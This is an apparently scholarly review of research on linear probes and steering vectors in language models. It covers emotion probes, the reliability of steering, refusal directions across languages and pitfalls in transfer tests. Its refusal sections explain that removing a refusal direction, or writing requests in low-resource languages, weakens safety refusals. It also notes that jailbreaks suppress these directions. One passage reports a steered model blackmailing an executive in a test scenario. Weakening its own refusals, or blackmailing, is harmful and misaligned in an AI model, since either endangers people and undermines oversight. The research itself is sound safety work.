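Sofroniew and colleagues also trained a probe to detect an emotion that a character has throughout a dialogue, even while hiding it or discussing something else. The probe picked the right emotion out of 15 for 39% to 83% of new examples from its five training scenarios, compared with 7% for guessing. It responded weakly to ordinary documents, and the passages it scored highest had little visible emotional content. The researchers suspected that the probe had overfit, and suggested that any lasting emotional state is probably encoded non-linearly or stored where attention can retrieve it when needed.

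The weak response supports the overfitting explanation, but the suggestion about the model is much less secure, because one probe's failure doesn't rule out other linear directions. The ordinary documents also had no labels for hidden emotions, and a passage that conceals an emotion may well look unemotional. A better test would use novels with labelled passages in which a character hides a known feeling.

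#### Other datasets and languages

*Do LLMs "Feel"?* controls for word valence in another way. It prompts the model to express different emotions about texts that contain no emotion words. This separates the expressed emotion from the valence of the input text, but not from the instruction to express it.

Emotions also appear to have related representations across languages. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports similar subspaces in eight datasets that include English tweets, German plays, Hindi short stories and Italian online comments. Ries, Deas and McKeown (2026), in *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure*, compared the representations of emotion words in three models. Related words from different languages grouped together, but the arrangement of emotions differed between languages. Neither result guarantees that a vector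 found in one language will work in another.

### Steering vectors under new prompts

A steering vector can fail to transfer, just as a probe can. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) used the method of Panickssery and colleagues to make vectors for 40 datasets, mostly about a model's personality and attitudes. They tested Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on questions with two possible answers, one of which showed the target behaviour.

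For each question, they measured the model's preference for that answer as the difference between the two answers' logits, the raw scores from which the model calculates probabilities. They repeated this with multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the steerability. For example, if the preference is −1, 1 and 3 at multipliers of −1, 0 (no steering) and 1, the steerability is 2. A negative slope means that the vector lowers the preference it was meant to raise.

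Steerability varied widely between questions on the same behaviour, and in several datasets almost half the questions had a negative slope. Some of the variation depended on whether the target answer was "A" or "B", or "Yes" or "No". Tan and colleagues had balanced these labels in the training data, which should keep a preference for "A" out of the average vector, but balancing cannot ensure that the vector has the same effect whichever answer is the target.

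The transfer test added instructions to show more or less of the behaviour, either in the user's message or in the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model). Behaviours that were easy to steer with the original prompts mostly remained so with the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. These correlations compare only the order of the datasets, so a vector could keep its rank while losing much of its effect. Steering was weaker on average with the new prompts, especially in Qwen.

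Vectors also tended to transfer less well when the unsteered model behaved differently under the two prompts. The correlation was weak, but it matters because people often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found the same unreliability on 36 datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering moved about a third of examples the wrong way, with rates from 3% to 50% in individual datasets. It worked better when the differences between positive and negative activations pointed in similar directions across examples, and when the two classes were well separated along the steering vector.

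Steering vectors made from the same examples with different prompts had cosines as low as 0.07, yet their average effects were similar. The vectors may share a component that affects the output and differ in components that don't. If two vectors share a component of length 1, and each also has a separate component of length 3.6 that doesn't affect the output, their cosine is 1/(1 + 3.6²), or 0.07, but they have the same steering effect. A low cosine between steering vectors, like one between probes, is therefore weak evidence for separate concepts.

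In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), Braun argues that steering is unreliable when no single direction approximates the target behaviour well. The correlations fit this explanation, but they come from one layer of one model and mostly from one steering strength.

### Sentiment steering in eleven languages

Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) report the newest cross-language figures in *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*. They averaged activations separately for very pleasant and very unpleasant words from an English word list, then added the difference between the two averages to the activations of three models as they continued neutral prompts. A continuation counted as a success only if it had the intended sentiment and stayed in the prompt's language. The table gives success rates for the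 English vectors in seven of the languages.

| Language | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95% | 45% | 66% |
| Chinese | 87% | 53% | 34% |
| Indonesian | 82% | 43% | 39% |
| Basque | 55% | 9% | 20% |
| Hausa | 55% | 2% | 9% |
| Javanese | 38% | 10% | 5% |
| Sundanese | 26% | 5% | 8% |

Vectors made by combining word lists from all 11 languages helped a little. In the four languages with a moderate amount of training data, the average success rate rose by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the model. In Hausa, Javanese and Sundanese, only Gemma improved significantly, by 2 points.

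The low scores reflect different kinds of failure. Steered Qwen wrote in Hausa 62% of the time, but only 5% of its continuations had the intended sentiment. Llama's continuations of Javanese prompts had the intended sentiment 34% of the time, but only 30% were in Javanese, and few met both conditions. Much of Llama's failure was therefore in not writing in Javanese. The unsteered model's rate of writing Javanese would show whether steering made this worse.

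The high scores don't identify the concept either. A vector made from isolated words changed the sentiment of whole passages in Gemma. It may represent the writer's attitude, or it may only make pleasant words more likely, which would also produce passages that a judge rates as positive. A prompt that requires sarcasm would help to distinguish these explanations, because a vector for a positive attitude should then produce fewer pleasant words.

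### Why a readable direction may fail to steer

A probe works if activations from the two classes lie at different points along its direction. Steering works only if later layers respond to movement along that direction. For a small steering strength α, the change in an output score m is approximately

Δm ≈ α(g·w)

where w is the steering vector and g is the gradient, which gives the rate at which m changes with each entry of the activation. The accuracy of a probe doesn't depend on g.

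Suppose a model stores sentiment in two entries of its activations, but later layers use only the second. A probe with w = (1, 0) can classify every review correctly, but adding w has no effect because g = (0, 1). Something similar could explain why the two city-facts probes detected truth about equally well but steered very differently.

The gradient g can also vary between inputs. Suppose w = (1, 1), and g is (1, 0.5) for half of the inputs and (1, −1.5) for the rest. At α = 1, steering changes the score by 1.5 for the first half and by −0.5 for the second. The average effect is positive, but the score moves in the wrong direction for half of the inputs. This could happen even if w detects the same concept in every input.

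Steering can also fail because of the strength chosen. A small push may leave the model's answer unchanged, while a large one may move the activations outside the range that later layers can process. Laurent and colleagues observed incoherent text at higher strengths, particularly with English vectors. In Gemma, even the multilingual vector was about 2.5 times as long as one made from Javanese words, which they think is why it disrupted Javanese text. Shortening the multilingual vector to the length of the Javanese one would test this explanation.

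Models process negation at different stages, which suggests that a layer suitable for one kind of text may be unsuitable for another. A steering vector may also have to overcome a model's strong tendency to do something else, whereas a probe can succeed without changing the model's behaviour. Laurent and colleagues found that Llama mostly stayed neutral in Javanese and Sundanese even though its sentiment directions were well aligned across languages.

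Even the choice of which outcome to measure can hide a steering effect. Sofroniew and colleagues steered an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional scenario where it could blackmail an executive who was having an affair. Subtracting the "calm" vector increased blackmail, but at the highest strength the model often emailed the whole company about the affair instead. If they had counted only blackmail attempts, the vector would have seemed to be losing its effect.

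Reading and steering can nevertheless agree closely. In another experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues measured how strongly each of 35 emotion vectors correlated with the model's preferences between activities, then steered with the same vectors. The two sets of results correlated at 0.85. Such agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone that the model uses what the vectors measure.

When a transferred vector fails to steer, a vector made from the target data serves as a baseline, as the diagonal does in a transfer matrix. Tan and colleagues divide the steerability of the transferred vector by that of the target's own vector. A low ratio suggests that the transferred direction is the problem, while weak steering by both vectors suggests a problem with the target, the layer or the steering strength. Laurent and colleagues extracted a Javanese vector to measure its length but did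 not steer with it, so we cannot tell from their results whether the English direction is wrong for Javanese or whether these models' Javanese is hard to steer with any vector of this kind.

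## Refusal directions across languages

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a model's activations accounts for much of this behaviour. They computed this "refusal direction" by subtracting the mean activation on harmless requests from the mean activation on harmful ones. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them refuse harmful requests less often.

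The name "refusal direction" may be wrong, because at least three concepts fit the data. The direction could represent the harmfulness of the request, the model's decision to refuse, or a higher chance that the reply opens with words like "I'm sorry". All three usually occur together when a request is harmful. Tests in other languages can help tell them apart, because translating a request changes the words of the refusal but not the harm.

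### Harm or refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harm from refusal by using harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's request, the activations grouped by harm, so harmful requests that the model answered lay near other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, a few formatting tokens later, the activations grouped by whether the model refused.

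*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* acknowledges another possible explanation for the grouping at the end of the prompt. The activations there might still represent harm, with the model misjudging how harmful the requests it handles wrongly are. To test this, Zhao and colleagues made a direction from each position and added it while the model answered "Could this user prompt cause harm?" about a request. The model had to reply "Certainly" for yes and "No" otherwise.

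For a request about making a cake, the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while the refusal direction left it at "No". The second result is weak evidence because the answer was already "No". A dangerous request is a better test, and for one, Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", the opposite of what a harm direction should do. The cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

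The refusal direction may represent the wording of refusals more than the decision to refuse. In this task, "No" means that the request is safe, so it isn't a refusal. But a model pushed to decline might answer "No" because, of the two permitted answers, it is closer to a refusal.

The evidence that a probe detects wording is clearer for a different kind of refusal, in which the model declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge. The probe in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) separates these refusals from wrong answers in Qwen3-1.7B. When the researchers translated the probe's direction into output tokens, they got the opening words of refusals. A difference-in-means direction also picked up the topic of the question and how current the facts were. Neither direction has been compared with the one for refusing harmful requests.

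Other evidence suggests that the direction represents harm rather than refusal. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), harmless requests that the model wrongly refused lay among the requests it answered. A direction that tracked refusal should have separated the two groups. Researchers may therefore be using "refusal direction" for different things, depending on the layer and token position they read.

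Harm and refusal can also be separate steps in one process. Adding the harm direction made models refuse harmless requests, as we would expect if refusal depends on a judgement of harm. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports similar evidence from OLMo, an open model. Swapping more of the model's moral information between prompts changed its moral judgements more, but the effect on refusal levelled off at the effect of a single harm direction. *HARC* (2026) reports that some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) suppress the harm direction, while others suppress the refusal direction.

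### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse requests that are incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. A cosine of 0.5 would be consistent with each direction combining a shared component with an equally long component specific to its category.

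Adding any of the 11 directions raised refusal by about the same amount, and Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control. But at the strengths they report in most detail, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of harmful requests and 93% to 100% of harmless ones. When a model refuses almost everything, even very different directions will seem to have the same effect. The results at weaker strengths are more informative. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests still rose together, although the directions from some categories unrelated to safety took effect a little more gradually.

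The directions differed more in the wording they produced. The direction made from requests that treat the model as a person produced refusals about not being human, while the one made from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Removing the safety direction weakened safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 in several other categories. Joad and colleagues also analyzed the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe each activation using only a few components. They found a small set of components shared by all the categories and many specific to one or a few.

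### Fourteen languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated English requests into 13 other languages with Google Translate and measured how often three chat models complied with 572 harmful requests in each language. Compliance rates ranged from 0.4% to 9.6% in English and from 57% to 83% in Yoruba. The researchers call a language "safety-aligned" if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it.

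They then made a refusal direction for each language. The directions were roughly parallel, and removing the English one weakened refusal in every language. Directions made from German, Chinese and Thai had similar effects, while Yoruba directions transferred poorly. Adding a direction from English, German or Thai lowered compliance to near zero in most languages, but in Yoruba, adding the English direction lowered Gemma's compliance only from 58% to 28%.

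This transfer is good evidence that the direction does more than make particular English words more likely. The models' refusals typically begin with "I" in English, "Ich" in German and "我" in Chinese, so a direction with only that effect should have done little in Chinese. The direction could still represent the opening of a refusal in a form that doesn't depend on the language.

The results do not show whether the directions represent harm or refusal. Before computing them, Wang and colleagues dropped every harmful request for which the model would probably not begin its reply with a typical refusal word. The remaining harmful requests were ones the model was likely to refuse, so both concepts fit them equally well.

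If the directions are parallel, why do models refuse less often in some languages? Wang and colleagues suggest that the activations for harmful and harmless requests are poorly separated there. They measured this with the silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance a to its own group with its average distance b to the other group:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average over all points is near 1 for compact, distant groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. In Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.50 for English, 0.22 for German and 0.32 for Yoruba. Yet the model complied with 3.5% of harmful requests in German and 83% in Yoruba, so poor separation by this measure cannot fully explain the difference in compliance.

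A low silhouette score also doesn't mean a probe would fail. Suppose the activations for harmful and harmless requests differ by exactly 2 in one entry, while 1,000 other entries vary randomly with variance 1. A probe that uses only the informative entry makes no mistakes. But the activations for two requests of the same kind are typically √2000 ≈ 44.72 apart, compared with √2004 ≈ 44.77 for two requests of different kinds. The silhouette score is therefore only about 0.001.

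### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only language in that study with very few resources for language technology. Ivanova (2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In English, this model complied with 5% of harmful requests and had a silhouette score of 0.356.

| Language | Compliance | Compliance after adding the English direction | Silhouette score |
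|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.065 |

Compliance fell by 47 percentage points in Bashkir and 49 in Tajik, which Ivanova describes as only a partial effect. The model's later layers therefore do respond to the English direction when a request is in one of these languages.

Removing a direction is harder to interpret, because the model already complies with most harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik. If compliance starts at 0.88, it can rise by no more than 0.12. Ivanova corrects for this ceiling by dividing the change in compliance by the largest possible increase:

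Δ = (c_after − c_before) / (1 − c_before)

A score of 1 means no refusals remain, 0 means no change, and a negative score means the model refused more often. For example, removing the English direction raised compliance in Bashkir from 0.879 to 0.977, which gives Δ = 0.81 even though the increase is less than 0.1. The table shows the corrected scores implied by her compliance rates.

| Direction from ↓ / Tested in → | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
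|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The diagonal cells, which test each direction in its own language, are the most important. Removing the Bashkir or Tajik direction did not weaken refusal even in its own language, so these directions may be bad estimates. We would expect a bad estimate to fail in other languages too, whether or not the languages share a representation of refusal. We therefore cannot use the Bashkir direction's score of 0.01 in English to determine whether Bashkir and English share one.

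The English direction removed most of the remaining refusals in both languages, so the lack of room to increase compliance does not fully explain the failures on the diagonal. But with so little room, small changes in compliance move the corrected scores a lot. In Tajik, a change of one percentage point moves the score by about 0.12. The −1.30 for Bashkir comes from a fall in compliance from 0.88 to 0.72, a real effect in the wrong direction, but smaller than the score makes it look.

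Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 0.25 to 0.72 in Belarusian and from 0.05 to 0.33 in English, so the direction seems to contain part of what the model uses to refuse in those languages. Ivanova's conclusion that the Bashkir and Tajik directions do not reliably affect refusal in any language is therefore too strong for Tajik.

Several things could explain why a direction fails in its own language. Ivanova followed Wang and colleagues' method, and their filter may leave few harmful requests to average in a language where the model rarely refuses. The difference in means could also mostly reflect harm, topic or translation errors. Ivanova checked the machine translations herself, using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi.

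Layer 30 may also be the wrong layer. Ivanova extracted the English direction there, and the Bashkir direction at that layer was almost orthogonal to it. The two languages aligned better at layers 35 to 40, while Tajik aligned best at layers 20 to 25. A more informative test would add each language's own direction at the layer that works best for that language. Compliance in Bashkir and Tajik is high enough that an effective direction should clearly lower it.

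### Can a model recognise harm without refusing?

A model may refuse less often in some languages because it fails to recognise harm, or because it recognises harm but still does not refuse. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each language, they computed the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and safe requests, then measured how much of the English direction it contained. The share was often negative, and it was below 10% in every case except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27%.

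They take this as evidence against a universal representation of harm. But their measure uses only the English direction, and a different direction might separate harmful from safe requests in Twi well. Training a probe on Twi requests would test this.

Oppong and colleagues suggest that the models encode the harmful concepts but fail to connect them to refusal. Part of their evidence is that literal translations and culturally adapted versions of the harmful requests gave almost the same direction, with cosines of 0.95 to 0.996. However, they subtracted the same safe mean from both versions, so anything else that distinguished the harmful requests from the safe ones, such as style, would also make the two directions similar.

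*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) gives more direct evidence that harm recognition and refusal can occur separately. It examines a multilingual model in English and several Indian languages. A probe identified the language of a request with 99.6% accuracy at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% by layer 18, compared with 17% for guessing. The middle layers, where the languages were hardest to tell apart, carried a harm signal shared across the languages, though it was stronger in English.

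This harm signal was nearly orthogonal to the change in activations that accompanied refusal, with cosines of at most 0.10. A low cosine alone is weak evidence that the two are distinct, but harm was also most separable at layer 9, while the change that accompanied refusal kept growing into the late layers. A model could therefore detect harm in every language but refuse more often in some than in others. However, the harm signal was modest, with class means 0.95 standard deviations apart at its peak. This corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.75 if the scores are normally distributed.

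### Truth and grammar in many languages

Researchers studying truth probes have made the comparison that is missing for Bashkir and Tajik by testing each language's own activations. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same 1,500 claims in eight languages. Llama-3B's verdicts on the Arabic claims had an AUROC of 0.523, close to chance, while a linear probe on its activations for the same claims scored 0.871.

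A truth direction learned from English can fail in Arabic even though the model encodes truth equally well in both languages. Suppose that true English claims have activations (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0), and false ones have (−2, 1, 0) and (−2, −1, 0). The first entry separates them, so a direction learned from English relies on it. In Arabic, suppose the true claims are at (4, 7, 0) and (6, 7, 0), and the false ones are at (4, 3, 0) and (6, 3, 0). The first entry no longer separates true from false, but the second does so perfectly.

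To test this explanation, Ahmad and colleagues used pairs of translated claims to find a shift and rotation that aligned each language's activations with the English ones. Applying these at up to three layers raised the AUROC of Llama-3B's Arabic verdicts to 0.841. The average AUROC across all models and non-English languages rose from 0.823 to 0.859. When they mismatched the translations before fitting the rotation, performance fell well below that of the unmodified models, so the improvement depended on matching the meanings.

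Part of the gap between languages remained, with probes averaging 0.910 outside English and 0.935 in English. This suggests that the models also encode truth somewhat less clearly in other languages. To apply the same alignment to refusal, researchers could align Bashkir activations with English ones using harmless translated sentences, then check whether an English harm probe works on Bashkir requests.

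Grammar provides evidence of more direct sharing. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained probes for properties such as tense, number and gender in 23 languages. They used sparse autoencoders to find the 32 components that most influenced each probe. For some properties, up to half of these components were the same across languages, and one component was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. In Llama-3-8B, removing every component shared by at least two languages lowered the probes' average accuracy to 61%, which is close to chance.

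Brinkmann and colleagues also noticed that some components strongly affected a probe but had little effect on the text the model wrote. In translation tests, changing one shared component was often enough to alter the tense, number or gender of the output, but for some properties it was not.

If a model represents grammar similarly across languages, it is more plausible that it also represents harm similarly, but this is only weak evidence that it represents refusal similarly. A model encounters grammar in all its training text, in every language, whereas developers teach refusal mainly through later safety training, much of it in English. A model could therefore learn to understand requests in Bashkir without learning to refuse the harmful ones.

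## Failures that come from the test

Removing the Bashkir refusal direction did not weaken refusal even in Bashkir, so its failure to weaken refusal in English was uninformative. Several other problems with a transfer test can make a probe fail, whatever concept it detects. Most leave a recognisable sign, and researchers can usually rule them out with an easy control.

### A threshold that no longer fits

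A probe can rank new examples well and still misclassify many of them, because a new style of text may shift all the scores. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite 500 medical exam questions in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's words, clinical notes and casual internet English. They used four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and trained logistic-regression probes on the textbook versions to detect whether an answer was correct.

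The average AUROC was 0.775 for the textbook style and 0.095 lower for the others. That drop is about a third of the textbook score's margin over chance, so the ranking did get worse. But the best threshold changed far more, and in one model it ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across the four styles, on a scale from 0 to 1. Anyone who kept the textbook threshold for the other styles could have mistaken a moderate loss for a complete failure.

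A high AUROC with poor accuracy is the sign of a shifted threshold, and refitting only the threshold on some labelled target examples controls for this. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that thresholds for detecting harmful requests also fail to carry over between datasets. On a separate set of prompts, its probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. Those false alarms could come from the threshold or from the direction, and measuring how well the probes separate these requests from truly harmful ones, using AUROC, would help tell which.

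AUROC solves the problem only if all scores in the target set shift by the same amount. Suppose true and false statements score 2 and 0 in one format, and 12 and 10 in another. The probe ranks the statements perfectly within each format. But true statements in the first format score below false ones in the second, so the AUROC for an equal mixture is only 0.75. Researchers should calculate AUROC separately for each format.

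### Too few source examples

The direction of a probe made from few examples is partly noise. Suppose activations have 2,048 entries, each with variance 1 within a class, and the two class means are 10 apart. A difference-in-means direction made from n examples per class is the true difference plus noise, whose squared length averages 2 × 2,048/n. If two researchers each estimate this direction from their own n examples per class, the cosine between their results is about

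100 / (100 + 4,096/n)

With 32 examples per class, the cosine between the two probes is 0.44, although either probe would have an AUROC of almost exactly 1 on new source examples. The noise does more harm when the classes are closer together. If the target class means differ along the same direction but are 2 apart, a probe trained on 32 examples per class has a target AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the true direction. With 320 examples per class, the cosine rises to 0.89 and the target AUROC to 0.91.

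A cosine of 0.44 between probes from two datasets could thus mean that both probes estimate the same direction. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) allows for this by splitting the training patients into two halves and estimating the direction from each. It then compares other cosines with the cosine between the halves instead of with 1.

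*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) uses a different check for probes trained on 32 pairs of examples in 2,048 dimensions. The researchers resampled the pairs 200 times, retrained the probe each time, and called a direction stable if its average cosine with the original was above 0.8. This check is lenient because every resample reuses the same examples. In the invented case above, the difference-in-means direction from 32 examples per class would score about 0.8, although independent estimates have a cosine of only 0.44.

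Collecting more examples of just one class may not improve transfer much. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained spam detectors on 1 to 10 spam emails. Using 1,750 ordinary emails instead of an equally small number raised the best probes' average AUROC by 0.045 on new emails, but only 0.012 on text messages.

The fitting method can also amplify noise. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) moved probes from one language model to another, using a rotation that aligned the two models' activations. On TruthfulQA, it compared plain difference in means with a probe that partly corrected for noise in the source data. The plain version scored lower in the original model (0.87 against 0.93) but slightly higher in the new one (0.82 against 0.81). The correction gives more weight to directions along which the source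 activations hardly vary, and these directions were less reliable in the new model. Choosing a probe by its source score can therefore make transfer worse, although this may not be true of transfer between datasets in a single model.

### A different prompt or final token

Poulis and colleagues compared probes trained on bare statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France.", with probes trained on the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two kinds of probe were nearly orthogonal for simple facts. But the first kind used activations from the full stop in the bare statement, while the second used activations from the colon in the longer prompt.

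Several control prompts help to explain the difference:

- Changing the final colon to a full stop, so that the prompt ended in "Answer.", made almost no difference.
- Removing "Answer:" and reading the end of the statement gave directions close to those from bare statements, even though the question still came first.
- Replacing the question with "Green table running bright." but keeping "Answer:" also gave directions unlike those from bare statements in most layers, though the difference was smaller than with the question.

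The final token's position therefore had a large effect and its identity very little. Much of the near-orthogonality seems to come from reading the activation after the word "Answer" instead of at the end of the statement. The question adds to the effect but doesn't produce it on its own. The similarities between probes are also ordinary cosines, which can be low even when probes transfer well. For simple facts, probes trained on bare statements did much worse on the longer prompt only in certain layers.

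The instruction had a clearer effect on transfer between tasks. At layer 25, a probe trained on bare sums with two operations, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", transferred only weakly to simple, negated and paired city facts. When the prompt included an instruction to assess the statements, the probe's average AUROC on those facts was 0.96. For sums with one operation, the score rose from 0.96 to 1.0. The nonsense sentence and a neutral instruction to read the sentence did not have this effect, so the extra words alone cannot explain it.

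A model has little need to work out whether a sum is correct unless the prompt includes an instruction to judge it. A probe's failure to transfer from arithmetic to facts may therefore depend on the prompt's instructions. The effect of instructions varies between models. In the Gemma models, they mainly improved transfer from counting statements to simpler facts about cities.

The wording of the source prompts also matters. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes for whether a model recognises that it is being tested. He paired six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and put the same tasks into each. Directions made from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions made from different pairs. Noise from the choice of tasks cannot explain this gap. Reading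 only the last token gave similar results, 0.98 and 0.35.

A test may read different positions even when it appears to read the same one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* points out that the marker that opens the model's reply is several tokens long in Llama but shorter in Gemma, so the third token from the end has a different role in each. Researchers should choose a position by its role, such as the full stop after the statement, and keep the text around it constant.

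A probe can also fail when it is moved to a different position within the same model. Bhandari and colleagues took probes that read the word "True" or "False" after an answer and applied them to the end of the sequence when neither word was present. A small neural-network probe still worked well in Gemma-2-2b, but it was near chance in Llama-3.2-3B, and no probe was significantly better than chance in Qwen-2.5-3B.

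### Wording that predicts the label

A probe's success or failure may simply reflect the words in the two datasets. *How High Is 0.6?* uses a wording classifier as a baseline. It trains linear and non-linear classifiers to predict truth from each statement's words, pairs of neighbouring words, and strings of two to four characters. The classifier that does best on held-out source statements goes through the same transfer test as the probe.

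A baseline that used only the wording of the statements was 46% accurate on Marks and Tegmark's city statements and 65% accurate on their Spanish translations, but 99% accurate on the "larger than" dataset and 97% accurate on "smaller than". A high probe score on either number dataset is therefore little evidence that the model represents truth. The next table compares the baseline's accuracy after transfer with that of difference-in-means probes in two LLaMA-2 models.

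| Source | Target | Wording alone | 13B probe | 70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than and smaller than | Translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| Cities | Negated cities | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0% | 7% | 55% |

As with the transfer from number statements, the probes trained on both kinds of city statement succeeded where wording alone was at chance.

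The last row shows how wording alone can cause a reversal. In the source data, a statement containing "than ninety" is usually false, because few of the numbers are larger than ninety-something. In the target data, such statements are usually true. A classifier that relies on these phrases will therefore be wrong nearly every time on the target data, even if it doesn't represent truth, association or anything else about the meaning. The 13B probe made almost the same number of errors, so it may have learned similar clues. The 70B probe was 55% accurate, so it must have used something else as well.

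The reversal for negated cities has a different cause. The target dataset repeats every source statement with "not" inserted and the label flipped, so a classifier that has memorised the source pairs of cities and countries will get the negated statements wrong. Testing only on cities absent from the source would remove this problem. However, the evidence that memorisation explains the 70B probe's 37% is weak. The 35% comes from a non-linear classifier, while a linear one stayed near chance at 47%, and neither could predict the truth of new city statements in the source.

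Matching the baseline's accuracy also doesn't prove that a probe relies on wording, because the probe and the baseline could make different errors. A researcher can check whether they misclassify the same statements, or reword the target so that the baseline falls to chance and then test the probe again.

The same check is useful for other concepts. Noël found that a classifier based on words alone separated Arditi and colleagues' harmful and harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.993, so a probe's near-perfect score on these requests is weak evidence that the model represents harm. Activations add more information beyond the wording for sentiment, where *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.97 for a probe transferred between models and 0.83 for a wording classifier, which cannot reliably handle phrases like "not bad".

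### A model that does not know the answer

A truth probe cannot recover an answer that the model has not computed. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on counting statements about two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." Its AUROC was 0.57 on similar statements about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82.

The second score, like the diagonal of a transfer matrix, makes the first informative. It shows that a usable direction existed and that the two-city probe missed it. That probe may have learned to detect when every city matches, which is of little use for longer lists.

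Length could also have affected the result, because the five-city statements are longer, as Poulis and colleagues acknowledge. When probes were trained and tested on lists with the same number of cities, AUROC fell from about 1 for two cities to about 0.8 for three, and only slightly further for four and five. A steady effect of length would have produced a steadier decline. But this comparison does not test transfer between lists of different lengths, so length could still contribute to the failed transfer. Padding the two-city statements with neutral text to match the length of the five-city ones would test this.

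For sums with three operations, the baseline itself was poor. When the prompt asked "Is the following correct?", a probe trained on these sums scored only 0.59 on new ones.

One control is to keep only the items that the model answers correctly. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept spam emails only if the model, when asked whether the email was spam, gave "Yes" a higher probability than "No", and ordinary emails only if it did the opposite. They note that this still admits cases where the model is almost undecided. The filter also makes the label match the model's own answer in every example, so a probe for "the model would say yes" would fit the filtered data perfectly. A separate test has to rule out that candidate.

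#### Unfamiliar wording

Information about truth can also fade when a statement is written in an unusual way. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos and stray punctuation to true and false statements, rearranged their words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar the text was to a model by its perplexity:

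perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i given the earlier tokens. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

Haller and colleagues trained and tested their probes on the altered text, so their results correspond to the diagonal of a transfer matrix. In Llama 3.1 8B, linear and non-linear probes had AUROCs of at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original form, but their AUROCs fell as perplexity rose. The decline appeared in all four datasets. It was steepest in the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, and almost absent in Gemma-3 4B.

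Negation was an exception, as probes trained on negated statements worked about as well as those trained on the originals. This supports the view that earlier failures on "not" came from the trained probes. Translation was a different kind of exception because it lowered the scores without raising perplexity, so unfamiliarity as measured by perplexity cannot fully explain the lower scores. Errors in the machine translation may have contributed.

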